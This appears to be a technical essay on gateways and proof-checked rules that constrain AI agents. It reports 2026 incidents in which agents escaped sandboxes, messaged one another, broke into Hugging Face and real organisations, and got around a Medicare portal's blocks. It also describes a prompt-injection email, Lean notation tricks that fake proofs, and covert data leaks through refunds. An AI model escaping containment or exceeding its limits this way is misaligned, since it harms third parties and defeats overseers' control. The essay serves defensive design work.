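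Refusing all actions while the gateway is down also blocks useful ones. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and during those minutes the agent can't restart a failed server. The UT Austin slides allow an emergency path with stronger identity checks, logging and a later review, but they warn against treating an operator's absence as consent. Only people should be able to use the emergency path. If the agent can use it too, it has to be included in the list of routes.

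### What a gateway can enforce by refusing

Even a gateway that meets all of Anderson's requirements can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered a monitor that observes one run of a program step by step, has no information about what the program will do later, and can only halt it before a forbidden step. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties ("nothing bad happens"), not liveness properties ("something good eventually happens").

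Suppose an agent may take a shop's website offline for maintenance, but one rule forbids this during opening hours. If the agent asks at 11:00, the gateway checks the time against the rule and refuses. Another rule requires the agent to bring the site back eventually. If the agent takes the site down at 02:00 and it is still down at 02:30, the agent hasn't broken this rule, because it could still restore the site. That remains true however long the site stays down, so the gateway can never detect a violation. Halting the agent would only ensure that it never restores the site.

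In symbols, let *σ* be a complete run, *σ*[..*i*] its first *i* steps and *τ* any possible continuation. A rule *p* is a safety property if, for every run,

$$\neg p(\sigma) \implies \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \neg p(\sigma[..i]\,\tau)$$

A monitor can enforce a rule by halting the program only if every run that breaks the rule contains a step after which the violation can't be repaired. The monitor halts the program before that step. Runs that break the rule about opening hours contain such a step, but runs that break the rule about restoring the site do not, because after any number of steps the site could still come back.

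Adding a deadline turns a goal into a safety property. "Restore the site within 30 minutes" is one, because a missed deadline can't be repaired. But the monitor can't prevent a missed deadline, since halting the agent doesn't stop the clock. This is consistent with Schneider's theorem, under which every property such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but some safety properties may be unenforceable.

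In practice, the company can turn the promise into a precondition by having the gateway refuse to take the site offline unless a timer outside the agent's control is already set to restore it. A monitor can enforce that rule by refusing actions, but the company must add the timer to its trusted components. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later showed that a monitor able to insert its own actions, or hold some back, can enforce certain rules beyond safety properties. A gateway that restored the site itself would be such a monitor.

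Secrecy poses a different problem because the monitor watches only one run of the agent. The agent's messages reveal something about salaries if it would have sent different messages had the salaries been different, and checking this requires comparing runs. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding the agent from sending anything after it reads a certain file, but that would also block many harmless messages.

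### Boundaries that failed in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Australian government disclosed cases in which agents had exceeded limits that somebody believed were in place. These cases are evidence of how boundaries fail, but they can't show how often ordinary business agents would exceed their limits, because the agents involved ran without the usual safeguards, most of them in hacking tests.

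OpenAI's boundary was a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. Agents in many of these sandboxes were also supposed to work separately from one another. The sandbox's only permitted connection was to an internal service that downloaded software packages from the internet for agents to install. According to OpenAI, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service. From May they used it to leave one another messages, and later that month one of them reached the internet through it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July they broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its production servers. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

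The package service largely met Anderson's first requirement, since the agents' way out led through it. It failed the second when agents obtained administrator rights over it. It probably could never have met the third, because a general-purpose package manager is far too large for anyone to verify. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security vendor LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents' access to such a proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI provided the access so that models could install certain packages, but copying an approved set into each sandbox beforehand might have met most of that need without a live connection.

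The agents also found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet. These credentials were like the readable file in the worked example, except that they belonged to outsiders. The agents would have found them even if OpenAI had removed all its own keys, so only the closed network could have kept the agents from reaching them.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who dealt with an outage of the package service in early July did not understand what this meant. They rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found another way through. The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests.

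OpenAI has since built network controls meant to ensure that compromising one component isn't enough to reach the internet. It also requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This procedure fails closed, since the default is to pause, but these agents work fast enough to do a lot in half an hour.

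Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the boundary between the models and the internet was missing. The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did, and neither company knew. Models told to break into fictional targets broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

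The false statement in the prompt probably caused some harm itself, because the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In all four runs against one organisation, a model recognised that the target was real and continued anyway. A newer model stopped when it concluded that another target was real.

OpenAI reported a similar accident in a notice that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. It said a misconfigured Irregular environment had let a model reach the internet, where the model exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of its fictional target. The same kind of setup error affected models from two developers, which suggests that neither was checking the partner's network for itself.

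Anthropic conceded in August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. A classifier now blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners must now state the limits in the prompt as instructions rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, it admitted that its audits before release had given no sign of misalignment this severe. Whichever explanation is right, closing the connection would have prevented the models from reaching any of the three organisations.

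In Australia, the service's own check failed. In the early hours of 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending used a statistics portal meant to give researchers aggregated figures. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal blocked some of the agent's requests, and that the agent got around the blocks and reached files that were not public. OpenAI's notice to the agency, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), attributes this to a vulnerability that required no account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

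A network check on OpenAI's side would have helped little here. The task was to research public spending, so a government statistics site was a reasonable destination, and a filter that examines only destinations can't distinguish a query from an attack. OpenAI was in effect relying on the defences of the portal, a legacy system, and could not inspect them. A gateway that let the agent retrieve only published pages would have relied less on those defences.

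Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and worked to harden its systems. The responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected platform, and the government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents. The agency had not detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the event, in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and went unread for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

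## Writing the rules and choosing the evidence

A gateway that controls every route still needs rules to check each request against. Companies often start with an instruction such as "refund customers who have a genuine complaint, but be careful with large amounts". Software can't apply that instruction until somebody defines "genuine complaint" and "large amounts".

Researchers who test agents often skip this step too. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety. In 61% of them, the agent received no safety requirements, and in another 24% it received only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". One of the few checkable requirements barred an airline's agent from canceling a trip once the passenger had flown any part of it.

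### A refund rule

Suppose an online shop instructs an agent to handle refunds, and its managers then work out what they meant. The gateway should refuse every refund unless the order belongs to the customer who is logged in, the warehouse has received the return, and the carrier delivered the order within the past 30 days. The refund can't exceed what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds, and it must go back to the original card. A staff member must approve any refund above $50.

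```
refund(order_id, amount):
    result = REFUSE                          # the default

    customer  = login_service.current_customer()
    order     = order_database.get(order_id)
    delivered = carrier.delivery_date(order_id)
    returned  = warehouse.return_received(order_id)
    paid      = payment_processor.total_paid(order_id)
    refunded  = payment_processor.total_refunded(order_id)
    card      = payment_processor.original_card(order_id)

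    if every fact is present
       and order.customer == customer
       and returned
       and today - delivered <= 30 days
       and 0 < amount <= paid - refunded
       and (amount <= 50 or staff_approved(order_id, amount)):
           result = ALLOW refund of amount to card

    return result
```

The agent chooses only the order number and the refund amount. It can't specify a card, so nobody has to write a rule about which cards are acceptable. If a customer paid $80 and has already been refunded $30, the gateway rejects a request for $60, because only $50 remains, but allows one for $45 without staff approval. If the warehouse system is down, the gateway rejects the request because a required fact is missing.

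Many requirements fit this form. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements from three benchmarks, covering an airline, an in-car assistant and a medical records system, and judged that software could enforce 93 of them (74%). Five of the 93 needed rules about data flow or the order of actions, and the rest needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of a tool call. A language model wrote the medical requirements, so they may not resemble what a hospital would ask for. Without them, the share was 59 of 69 (86%).

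The remaining requirements were about tone, invented information, following a procedure, or common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can check for that word, but the check would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

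They also ran agents with the requirements only in the prompt. Depending on the model and benchmark, the agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks. With the checks in place, the figure was zero by construction. The more informative result is that the agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them. GPT-5's success rate rose from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks and from 59% to 72% on the in-car tasks, perhaps because a refusal came with an explanation and the agent could try something else. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models would presumably break fewer rules unaided.

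### Why the gateway fetches the facts itself

Evidence that the agent attaches to a request, such as a note that the warehouse has the parcel or a copy of the tracking page, is only the agent's claim, because the agent wrote or selected it. Using this evidence could save the gateway some work, but somebody who has tricked the agent into requesting a refund can use the same trick to make it supply the note.

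One check in Hong and colleagues' work has this weakness. The airline's cancellation tool originally took only a ticket number. Hong and colleagues added the user's identifier as a second argument, which the software compares with the ticket owner's identifier. But the agent fills in that argument, so an agent that can look up a booking could copy the owner's identifier and pass the check for anyone's ticket. In the refund rule, the login service supplies the customer's identity instead.

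The gateway can't rely on a fact it fetches itself if the agent can edit the source. If the support agent can mark parcels as received, the warehouse record is no more reliable than the agent's own claim. The gateway can accept a document that the agent forwards if the warehouse signed it, but it has to verify the signature, the order number and the date. Otherwise, the agent could reuse an old receipt for a different parcel.

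### Where an argument came from

A request can have valid arguments and rest on accurate facts and still do what an attacker wants. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber, and the agent finds an attacker's email announcing the plumber's "new bank details". The account exists and the amount is right. The fraudulent account number differs from the genuine one only in where it came from, so the system needs a data-flow rule that lets the agent pay an account number the user typed but not one it found in an email.

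The best-known design of this kind for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and returns only values, such as a name or a number. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

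In CaMeL, text planted in an email can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email. But the text can still change a value the plan uses, for instance by getting the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy function checks those records before each tool call.

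Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, extends CaMeL and uses four labels, in order of increasing suspicion:

$$\text{trusted} < \text{user} < \text{untrusted} < \text{qllm}$$

Constants in the plan are trusted, and values from the user's query have the label "user". Output from external tools is untrusted, and "qllm" marks anything the quarantined model produced. A value computed from several others takes the most suspicious label among them:

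$$\text{prov}(f(x_1, \dots, x_n)) = \max_i \text{prov}(x_i)$$

One sample rule forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount is untrusted or came from the quarantined model. The rule accepts an account number that the user typed but rejects one extracted from an email. Joining the extracted number to a bank code that the user typed doesn't change the result, because the combined value is labelled "qllm".

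This rule also blocks legitimate requests. A user who says "pay the invoice in my inbox" wants the agent to use the number in the email. The company could allow the number if it matches the supplier's entry in the accounts system or the user confirms it, but someone has to write each exception.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a rough idea of how much these restrictions limit useful work. They ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT without attacks on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT 51, and both blocked the same 17 harmless ones. Both failed on another 22 because the plans didn't do what the user wanted. The planner was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one would probably fail less often. It might also find permissible plans for some of the 17 blocked tasks, especially with CaMeLoT's plan repair, which the researchers had mostly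 switched off.

CaMeLoT's main addition is to check the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a finite model of its possible paths, and a program called a model checker examines all of them. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and can try again.

This partly overcomes Schneider's limit on monitors that see only past steps, because a model checker can reject a plan in which some path opens a ticket and never resolves or escalates it, though it can't ensure that the call to resolve the ticket succeeds. CaMeLoT may also reject safe plans because its analysis of loops is conservative, and it fully covers only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools with side effects. Some of the others depend on facts that are known only during execution, such as who can read a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL still runs its own checks then.

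Other successors track origins more finely. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes a contract for each tool with separate conditions for each argument, so a contract could allow an email to supply a message's text but not its recipient. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which follows untrusted data through the model as well as through ordinary code.

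### Leaks through permitted actions

Data-flow rules can also protect secrets, by refusing to send a value to anyone not allowed to read it. This works only if the system labels every value that depends on the secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) points out a gap in CaMeL's labelling. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a customer's private record shows a debt. If there is no debt, the program skips the change and CaMeL never labels the variable. The plan can then send out "no", which reveals that the customer has no debt.

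One such answer carries a single bit, which most systems of this kind tolerate, but 54 answers could convey any 16-digit number. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to determine in advance where information can flow.

Better labelling could close that gap, but no rule about data flow can close every gap. In 1973, Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program that handles a customer's private data from passing it to someone else. The program could hide the data in something it is supposed to send, such as the customer's bill. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program could read the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called this second kind of channel covert because nobody had intended it to carry information.

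An agent can also leak data through refunds that the rule allows. If it may refund any amount from one cent to $50, it has 5,000 choices, enough to encode about 12 bits in each refund. An accomplice with five eligible orders could work out another customer's 16-digit card number from the amounts, and every refund would obey the rule. The shop could have the gateway calculate the amount from the returned items. The agent would then choose only whether and when to request a refund, though even the timing can slowly carry a message. Never giving the agent the card numbers is a firmer protection.

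### What a solver's "yes" establishes

As a company adds rules, people lose track of what the rules permit in combination. Cedar, Amazon's language for authorisation rules, makes their combined effect easier to check. It refuses requests by default, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. The language has no loops, which helps an analysis tool translate a set of rules into logical formulas. A solver then finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.

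Suppose somebody simplifies the refund limit from "paid minus refunded" to just "paid". To find out whether the new rule is looser, the shop asks the solver for an amount *a*, a payment *p* and an earlier refund *r* that satisfy the new limit and break the old one:

$$0 < a \le p \quad \wedge \quad a > p - r$$

The solver could return *a* = 60, *p* = 80 and *r* = 30, a refund the old limit would have blocked. If it proved instead that no such values exist, the shop would know that the new limit allows no refund the old one would have blocked, whatever the amounts. Ordinary tests cover only the amounts somebody thought to try. The proof would not show whether the old limit was sensible.

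Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2027), in *FAVA*, run a solver before each consequential action, whereas in other designs the agent has to supply a proof. A language model first reads the task and the record of what the agent has done, and extracts the relevant facts and constraints. Fixed code turns these into a graph of sources, tools and destinations. Labels such as "secret" spread along the graph's edges unless a trusted step, such as a redaction tool, removes them. One rule is

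$$\forall v.\ \neg\,(H[v, \text{secret}] \wedge A[v, \text{net:send}])$$

which means that no step *v* may both carry secret data and have permission to send to the network. The solver either finds a set of permissions that satisfies every rule or returns the path that breaks one. The median check takes under a millisecond.

A "yes" therefore means the graph contains no flow that the rules forbid. Zhang and colleagues don't claim the graph is complete. In one case, the language model missed a code repository's requirements about tests and exports, so the solver had no constraint to apply and allowed an action the system should have blocked.

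In a test of 801 cases, FAVA blocked 631 of the 638 actions it should have blocked and allowed 94 of the 163 harmless ones. Its overall accuracy of 90.5% overstates its performance, because on the two largest sets of tasks it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless actions. It scored 90.8% and 84.4% on those sets, where a guard that refused everything would have scored 92.6% and 84.4%. Almost all the harmless actions FAVA allowed came from two other sets, the larger of which supplied ready-made evidence about what the agent had done.

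Some of the false refusals were deliberate, because FAVA also blocks an action that passes the solver's check if the language model has marked the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous. Others were misreadings, such as blocking an apology because it quoted an offensive phrase the user had provided. The solver seems reliable when the graph is good, and the model that builds the graph is the weak part. For a task as repetitive as refunds, it is probably better for people to write and review the rules in advance.

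### Cryptographic evidence of authorisation

When the shop runs the solver itself, it can rely on the answer. If it then forwards the refund to a payment company, that company must either trust the shop's claim that the request met the rule or see the customer's data. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this choice because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose using such proofs for individual requests. A valid proof would show that four conditions hold together:

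$$R_{CVA} = \text{BindPrincipal} \wedge \text{BindRequest} \wedge \text{BindContext} \wedge \text{SatisfyPolicy}$$

The first three conditions tie the proof to one agent's secret key, one request and one set of circumstances, and the fourth requires the private data to satisfy the policy. If someone changed the refund from $45 to $450, the proof would no longer verify. The prototype took about 352 milliseconds to produce a proof and 309 to verify one, including the time to start the program. It doesn't yet implement the condition on circumstances.

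The private data come from whoever makes the proof, and none of the four conditions requires anyone else to have signed the data. An agent that invented a return receipt could therefore produce a valid proof that the receipt satisfies the rule. A working system would need the warehouse to sign the receipt and the proof to include a check of that signature. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also stress that a valid proof doesn't show that the system then executed the same request.

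Proof-of-Guardrail provides evidence that a safeguard ran. When the developer of an online agent claims to filter its responses, users have no way to check. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the developer runs the agent and a public filter inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that can certify which code it runs. The environment signs a statement containing a hash of the filter's code and a hash of the user's message and the response. The user checks these hashes against the published code and the response they received.

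When Jin and colleagues altered the filter, the signed statement or the response, verification correctly failed each time. The system added 34% to response times on average. It also needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small machine that could run the agent normally.

The signed statement is valid even when the filter makes a mistake. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also study it and find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

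A shop could have both kinds of evidence for a refund and still refund a customer who sent back a box of bricks instead of the product. The zero-knowledge proof would show that the request met the rule, and the attestation would show that the filter ran. Neither would show that warehouse staff looked inside the box, or that the rule was the one the shop needed.

### Rules that users write

A shop can pay someone to write its rules, but people who use a personal agent may have to write their own. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether writing their own rules protects them. In August 2026, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying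 a lounge pass nobody had requested.

One group of 34 participants approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining 35 wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%. Those who decided every action blocked 60%, and those with the model blocked 54%. After adjustment, the rule writers trailed the first group by 20.1 percentage points and the second by 14.5, but only the 20.1-point gap remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of required actions was high throughout, at 94.1% for people who decided everything and 96.9% for those with the model, and Yan found no sign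 that rules reduced it. Rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 on average, but the model cut it further, to 10.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked for approval. When it asked about an overreach action, they approved it 67% of the time, while people who decided every action approved the same seven actions 40% of the time. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the rule-writing group, participants had approved 133 individually, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

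Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, and plenty of travellers would welcome that call. Excluding it lowers the approval rates to 61% and 32%, so it doesn't explain the gap. Yan can't identify the cause, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, so those who answered them may have been more permissive.

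The study lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. It also tested only four broad categories, so "never spend money" would have blocked the taxi that the user needed. A narrower rule, such as a spending limit for each trip, might have persuaded more people to commit in advance. But broad categories can't be the whole explanation. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for private information, where the rule would have blocked nothing the user needed because every request that day was overreach, although they couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules.

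### Precise rules that are wrong, and facts that go stale

A precise rule can still be wrong, and the refund rule above contains two mistakes. A customer whose parcel got lost can never get a refund, because the warehouse will never receive the return. The rule also refunds some customers too much. Suppose an order contains a $45 jacket and a $5 pair of socks, and the customer sends back only the socks. The warehouse records a return for that order, and the gateway then refunds the full $50 without staff approval.

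A solver could prove that this rule never refunds more than the customer paid, but that proof wouldn't reveal the mistake with the socks. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández say of their own proofs that a valid one can support a wrong decision if the encoded policy differs from the one the organisation intended. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the rule with real orders or ask the solver specifically about partial returns.

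Even a correct rule can fail if a fact changes after the gateway reads it. Say a customer has paid $80 and is owed a $50 refund. The agent requests the refund, gets no reply and sends the request again. Both requests reach the gateway before the payment processor has recorded either refund, so each passes the check and the customer receives $100.

The refund rule needs a separate age limit for each fact. The delivery date won't change, so yesterday's copy is good enough, but the refunded total can change within a second. The gateway has to reread that total at the commit point and handle refunds for the same order one at a time. Alternatively, the payment processor can refuse any refund larger than the remaining balance, since it holds the current figure.

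## Requiring a machine-checked proof for each action

To write its refund rule, the shop had to consider every refund the agent might request. A company can instead state only what must stay true, such as "spending never exceeds the budget", and require the agent to prove that each action keeps it true. Unlike He and Yu's decision records, these proofs are mathematical, and the gateway acts only after a program outside the agent's control checks them.

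The method works because an answer is often much easier to check than to find. Most people would need many attempts to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633. Given 89 and 97, they can confirm the answer with one multiplication, even if they distrust whoever supplied it. Likewise, finding a proof can take a long search, but a short program can check whether each step follows from fixed logical rules. The company can therefore leave the search to an agent it doesn't trust.

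### Proof-carrying code and authentication

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied this idea to packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. For speed, these programs run inside the operating system's kernel, where a malicious one could overwrite anything. In proof-carrying code, the kernel publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a filter may access only the packet and its own scratch memory. The filter's supplier attaches a proof that the machine code obeys this policy. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the filter with no further checks.

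The kernel took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check a filter's proof, and the filters ran faster than those made safe by three existing methods. The check didn't depend on who had written the filter. If someone later altered the code, either the proof would fail the check or the altered code would still obey the policy.

*Proof-carrying authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) applied the idea to requests for access instead of programs. Suppose a publisher lets a university's students read its journals. Alice's computer collects the publisher's signed statement that the registrar decides who counts as a student, and the registrar's signed statement that Alice is one. It then derives "Alice may read this journal" from these statements and sends the derivation with the request, so the publisher's server only has to check it.

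Appel and Felten needed this division of work because their logic is so expressive that no program can always decide whether a request follows from the statements. Bauer, Schneider and Felten later built a working version in which the client could gather pieces of a policy from different computers (*A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*).

In Appel and Felten's system, a proof shows only that somebody with the right authority allowed the request, so Alice's proof would be just as valid if she planned to copy the whole journal. An agent's proof has to cover the effects of its action, much as a proof in Necula and Lee's system covers what a program will do.

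### From a contract to a statement the agent must prove

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which every tool call carries such a proof. The system can constrain a person's own assistant, or an agent that one company hires from another and can't inspect. The two sides first sign a contract written in a formal language. Its clauses are conditions that must hold at every moment until the contract closes, and it can also contain a goal that, once met, releases payment.

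Each tool comes with a model that lists the states the system might pass through while the tool runs. For example, the model of a payment tool includes the moment before the payment, the payment in progress and a timeout. A model must include every state that occurs, and it may include others that never occur.

When the agent requests a call, the gateway, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the Airlock, works out what the agent must prove. They call this statement the obligation. Let *T* be the tool, *i* its input, *v* what the agent can see and *C* the clauses. The model *D* relates a starting state *s* to each state *s′* that the call might produce. The obligation is

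$$\text{Obl}_T(i,v) \iff \forall s:\ \big(\text{View}(s)=v \wedge C(s)\big) \Rightarrow \big(\exists s'.\,D_T(i,s,s')\big) \wedge \big(\forall s'.\,D_T(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big)$$

Here *s* ranges over the states in which the contract is running. For every such state that obeys the clauses and matches what the agent can see, the agent must show that the model covers the call and that every state the call might produce also obeys the clauses. Without the coverage requirement, an agent could "prove" a call safe because the model lists no outcomes for it.

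The agent writes the proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, or has another program write it. If the proof passes the check, the gateway carries out the call and returns the result. Otherwise, the gateway blocks the call and returns the reason the proof failed, and the agent can repair the proof or try something else. The agent never has to prove its whole plan or explain why it chose the action.

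The gateway must write the statement to be proved, because an agent could otherwise prove something easier. Lean allows users to define new notation, so an agent could submit a file that redefines the text of the obligation to mean "true". Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited notation this way in a system that accepts Lean proofs. Their remedy is to build the statement directly in the checker's internal language, where the agent's notation has no effect. *SafeVerify*, a script that compares submitted Lean files with a specification, guards against related tricks, such as adding an axiom to make the proof easier.

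### A trip with a 2,000-euro budget

In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Hotel commitments may not exceed 2,000 euros including fees, every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the passport may go only to the consulate. The gateway holds the passport and a separate 300 euros for the agency. Since no formula defines a good hotel, the parties appoint a fixed AI model with a fixed prompt as the expert that rates hotels from photos and reviews.

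The agency's agent first tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking complies with the clauses. It asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, the gateway returns the stored rating. The agent then gets a rating of 8 for another hotel, the Aurora, and books the first night there for up to 900 euros.

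Suppose it now wants to book the second night at a hotel with an acceptable rating, for up to *m* euros. The model says that the recorded total may stay at 900 or rise to 900 + *m*, and both must satisfy the budget clause. The first always does, so the agent has to prove

$$900 + m \le 2{,}000$$

If *m* = 1,100, the total is exactly 2,000, and the proof needs only a trivial calculation in Lean. If *m* = 1,101, the statement is false, so a sound checker will reject any supposed proof, however persuasive the agent's reasons for wanting the room are.

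The highest cap the agent can prove safe also depends on what it can see. If it knew only that the total so far was at most 1,000 euros, it would have to prove the booking safe for every total up to that amount. It could then prove no cap above 1,000 euros, even though the true limit was 1,100.

Next, the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to x@visa.io. The agent believes the email and requests a call to the sending tool. The tool's model includes a state in which that address has received the passport. The contract allows only the consulate to receive it, so the proof obligation is false and the gateway refuses the call. The gateway doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack. The agent can't paste the passport into another message either, because the gateway never shows the agent its contents.

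When the agent claims its 300 euros too early, the gateway refuses again. To collect the money, the agent must prove that the records contain a confirmed booking for each of the three nights and a granted visa. It can then collect without the family's consent, so the family can't withhold the fee after the work is done. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the gateway refunds the family.

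These clauses leave the agent a lot of freedom. If the expert had given the Belvedere a 7, the agent could have booked it at an inflated price to earn the commission. It could also spend the full 1,100 euros on the second night, leaving nothing for the third. The family would get its 300 euros back at the deadline but would have committed 2,000 euros to two nights of a three-night trip. Every call would have carried a valid proof, because the contract protects the budget but doesn't ensure that the trip can be completed.

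### When the world changes between requests

Prices and bills can change while the agent is looking for a proof, so the gateway runs its own control routine between the agent's calls. The routine checks the current state and then waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract.

In one of Ciliberto and colleagues' examples, a company gives an agent a budget for cloud jobs. A clause reserves enough of the budget to cover charges while the jobs shut down. If *b* is the bill, *r* the charge per minute, *h* the longest time in minutes that a shutdown can take and *B* the budget, the clause requires *b* + *rh* ≤ *B*.

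Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the bill has reached 880, a shutdown can take 10 minutes, and the control routine runs every 5 minutes. The agent asks to start jobs that cost 8 euros a minute. Ignoring charges during the launch itself, it has to prove that 880 + 8 × 10, or 960, is at most 1,000. At 13 euros a minute, the sum would be 1,010, and the gateway would reject the request.

Before each wait, the control routine checks that the budget can cover another 5 minutes plus a shutdown. At first it can, because 880 + 8 × 15 = 1,000. Five minutes later the bill is 920 and the same calculation gives 1,040, so the routine stops the jobs. The shutdown adds at most 80 euros, so the final bill can't exceed 1,000, whatever the agent does in the meantime.

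The agent also has to allow for the time its proof takes. It states how many control steps may pass before its call runs, and proves the call safe for every state those steps could produce. If the call hasn't run within that limit, the request expires. A higher limit gives the agent more time to find a proof but usually makes safety harder to prove.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction. The control routine starts the contract only in a state that obeys the clauses. The parties proved before the start that every other control step preserves the clauses, and the agent proves the same of each call before it runs.

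A second theorem concerns how the contract ends. The gateway pays the agency only if the goal holds in its records, and it refunds the family only after detecting a condition for termination. If the contract has a deadline, the gateway must begin the payment or the refund by then. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bank will complete the transfer.

These results concern the gateway's records. Ciliberto and colleagues need seven assumptions in all to extend them to actual money and hotel rooms, and to every possible agent.

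| Assumption | What it requires | A failure in the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets the agent "prove" that 2,001 ≤ 2,000 |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state the tool can produce | The booking tool adds a fee to the recorded total that its model omits |
| Initialisation and control | The control routine starts the contract within its clauses and keeps it there | The routine waits past the deadline |
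| Execution integrity | The gateway runs the exact call it checked, at most once | Someone changes 900 to 9,000 after the check |
| Fidelity | The records remain a true description of the world | A hotel charges more than the recorded cap |
| Adequacy | The clauses, applied to true records, imply the protection the parties specified | The family wants to limit all travel costs, but the clause counts only hotels |
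| Isolation | The agent can act only through the gateway | The agent finds a card number and books a room directly |

The theorem about the clauses needs the first four conditions. Fidelity and adequacy extend it to the real world. Isolation makes the result apply to every agent, because a tool's effects then don't depend on which agent requested it. None of the seven conditions requires the agent to be honest or its reasoning to be sound.

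### Compared with proving a policy safe in advance

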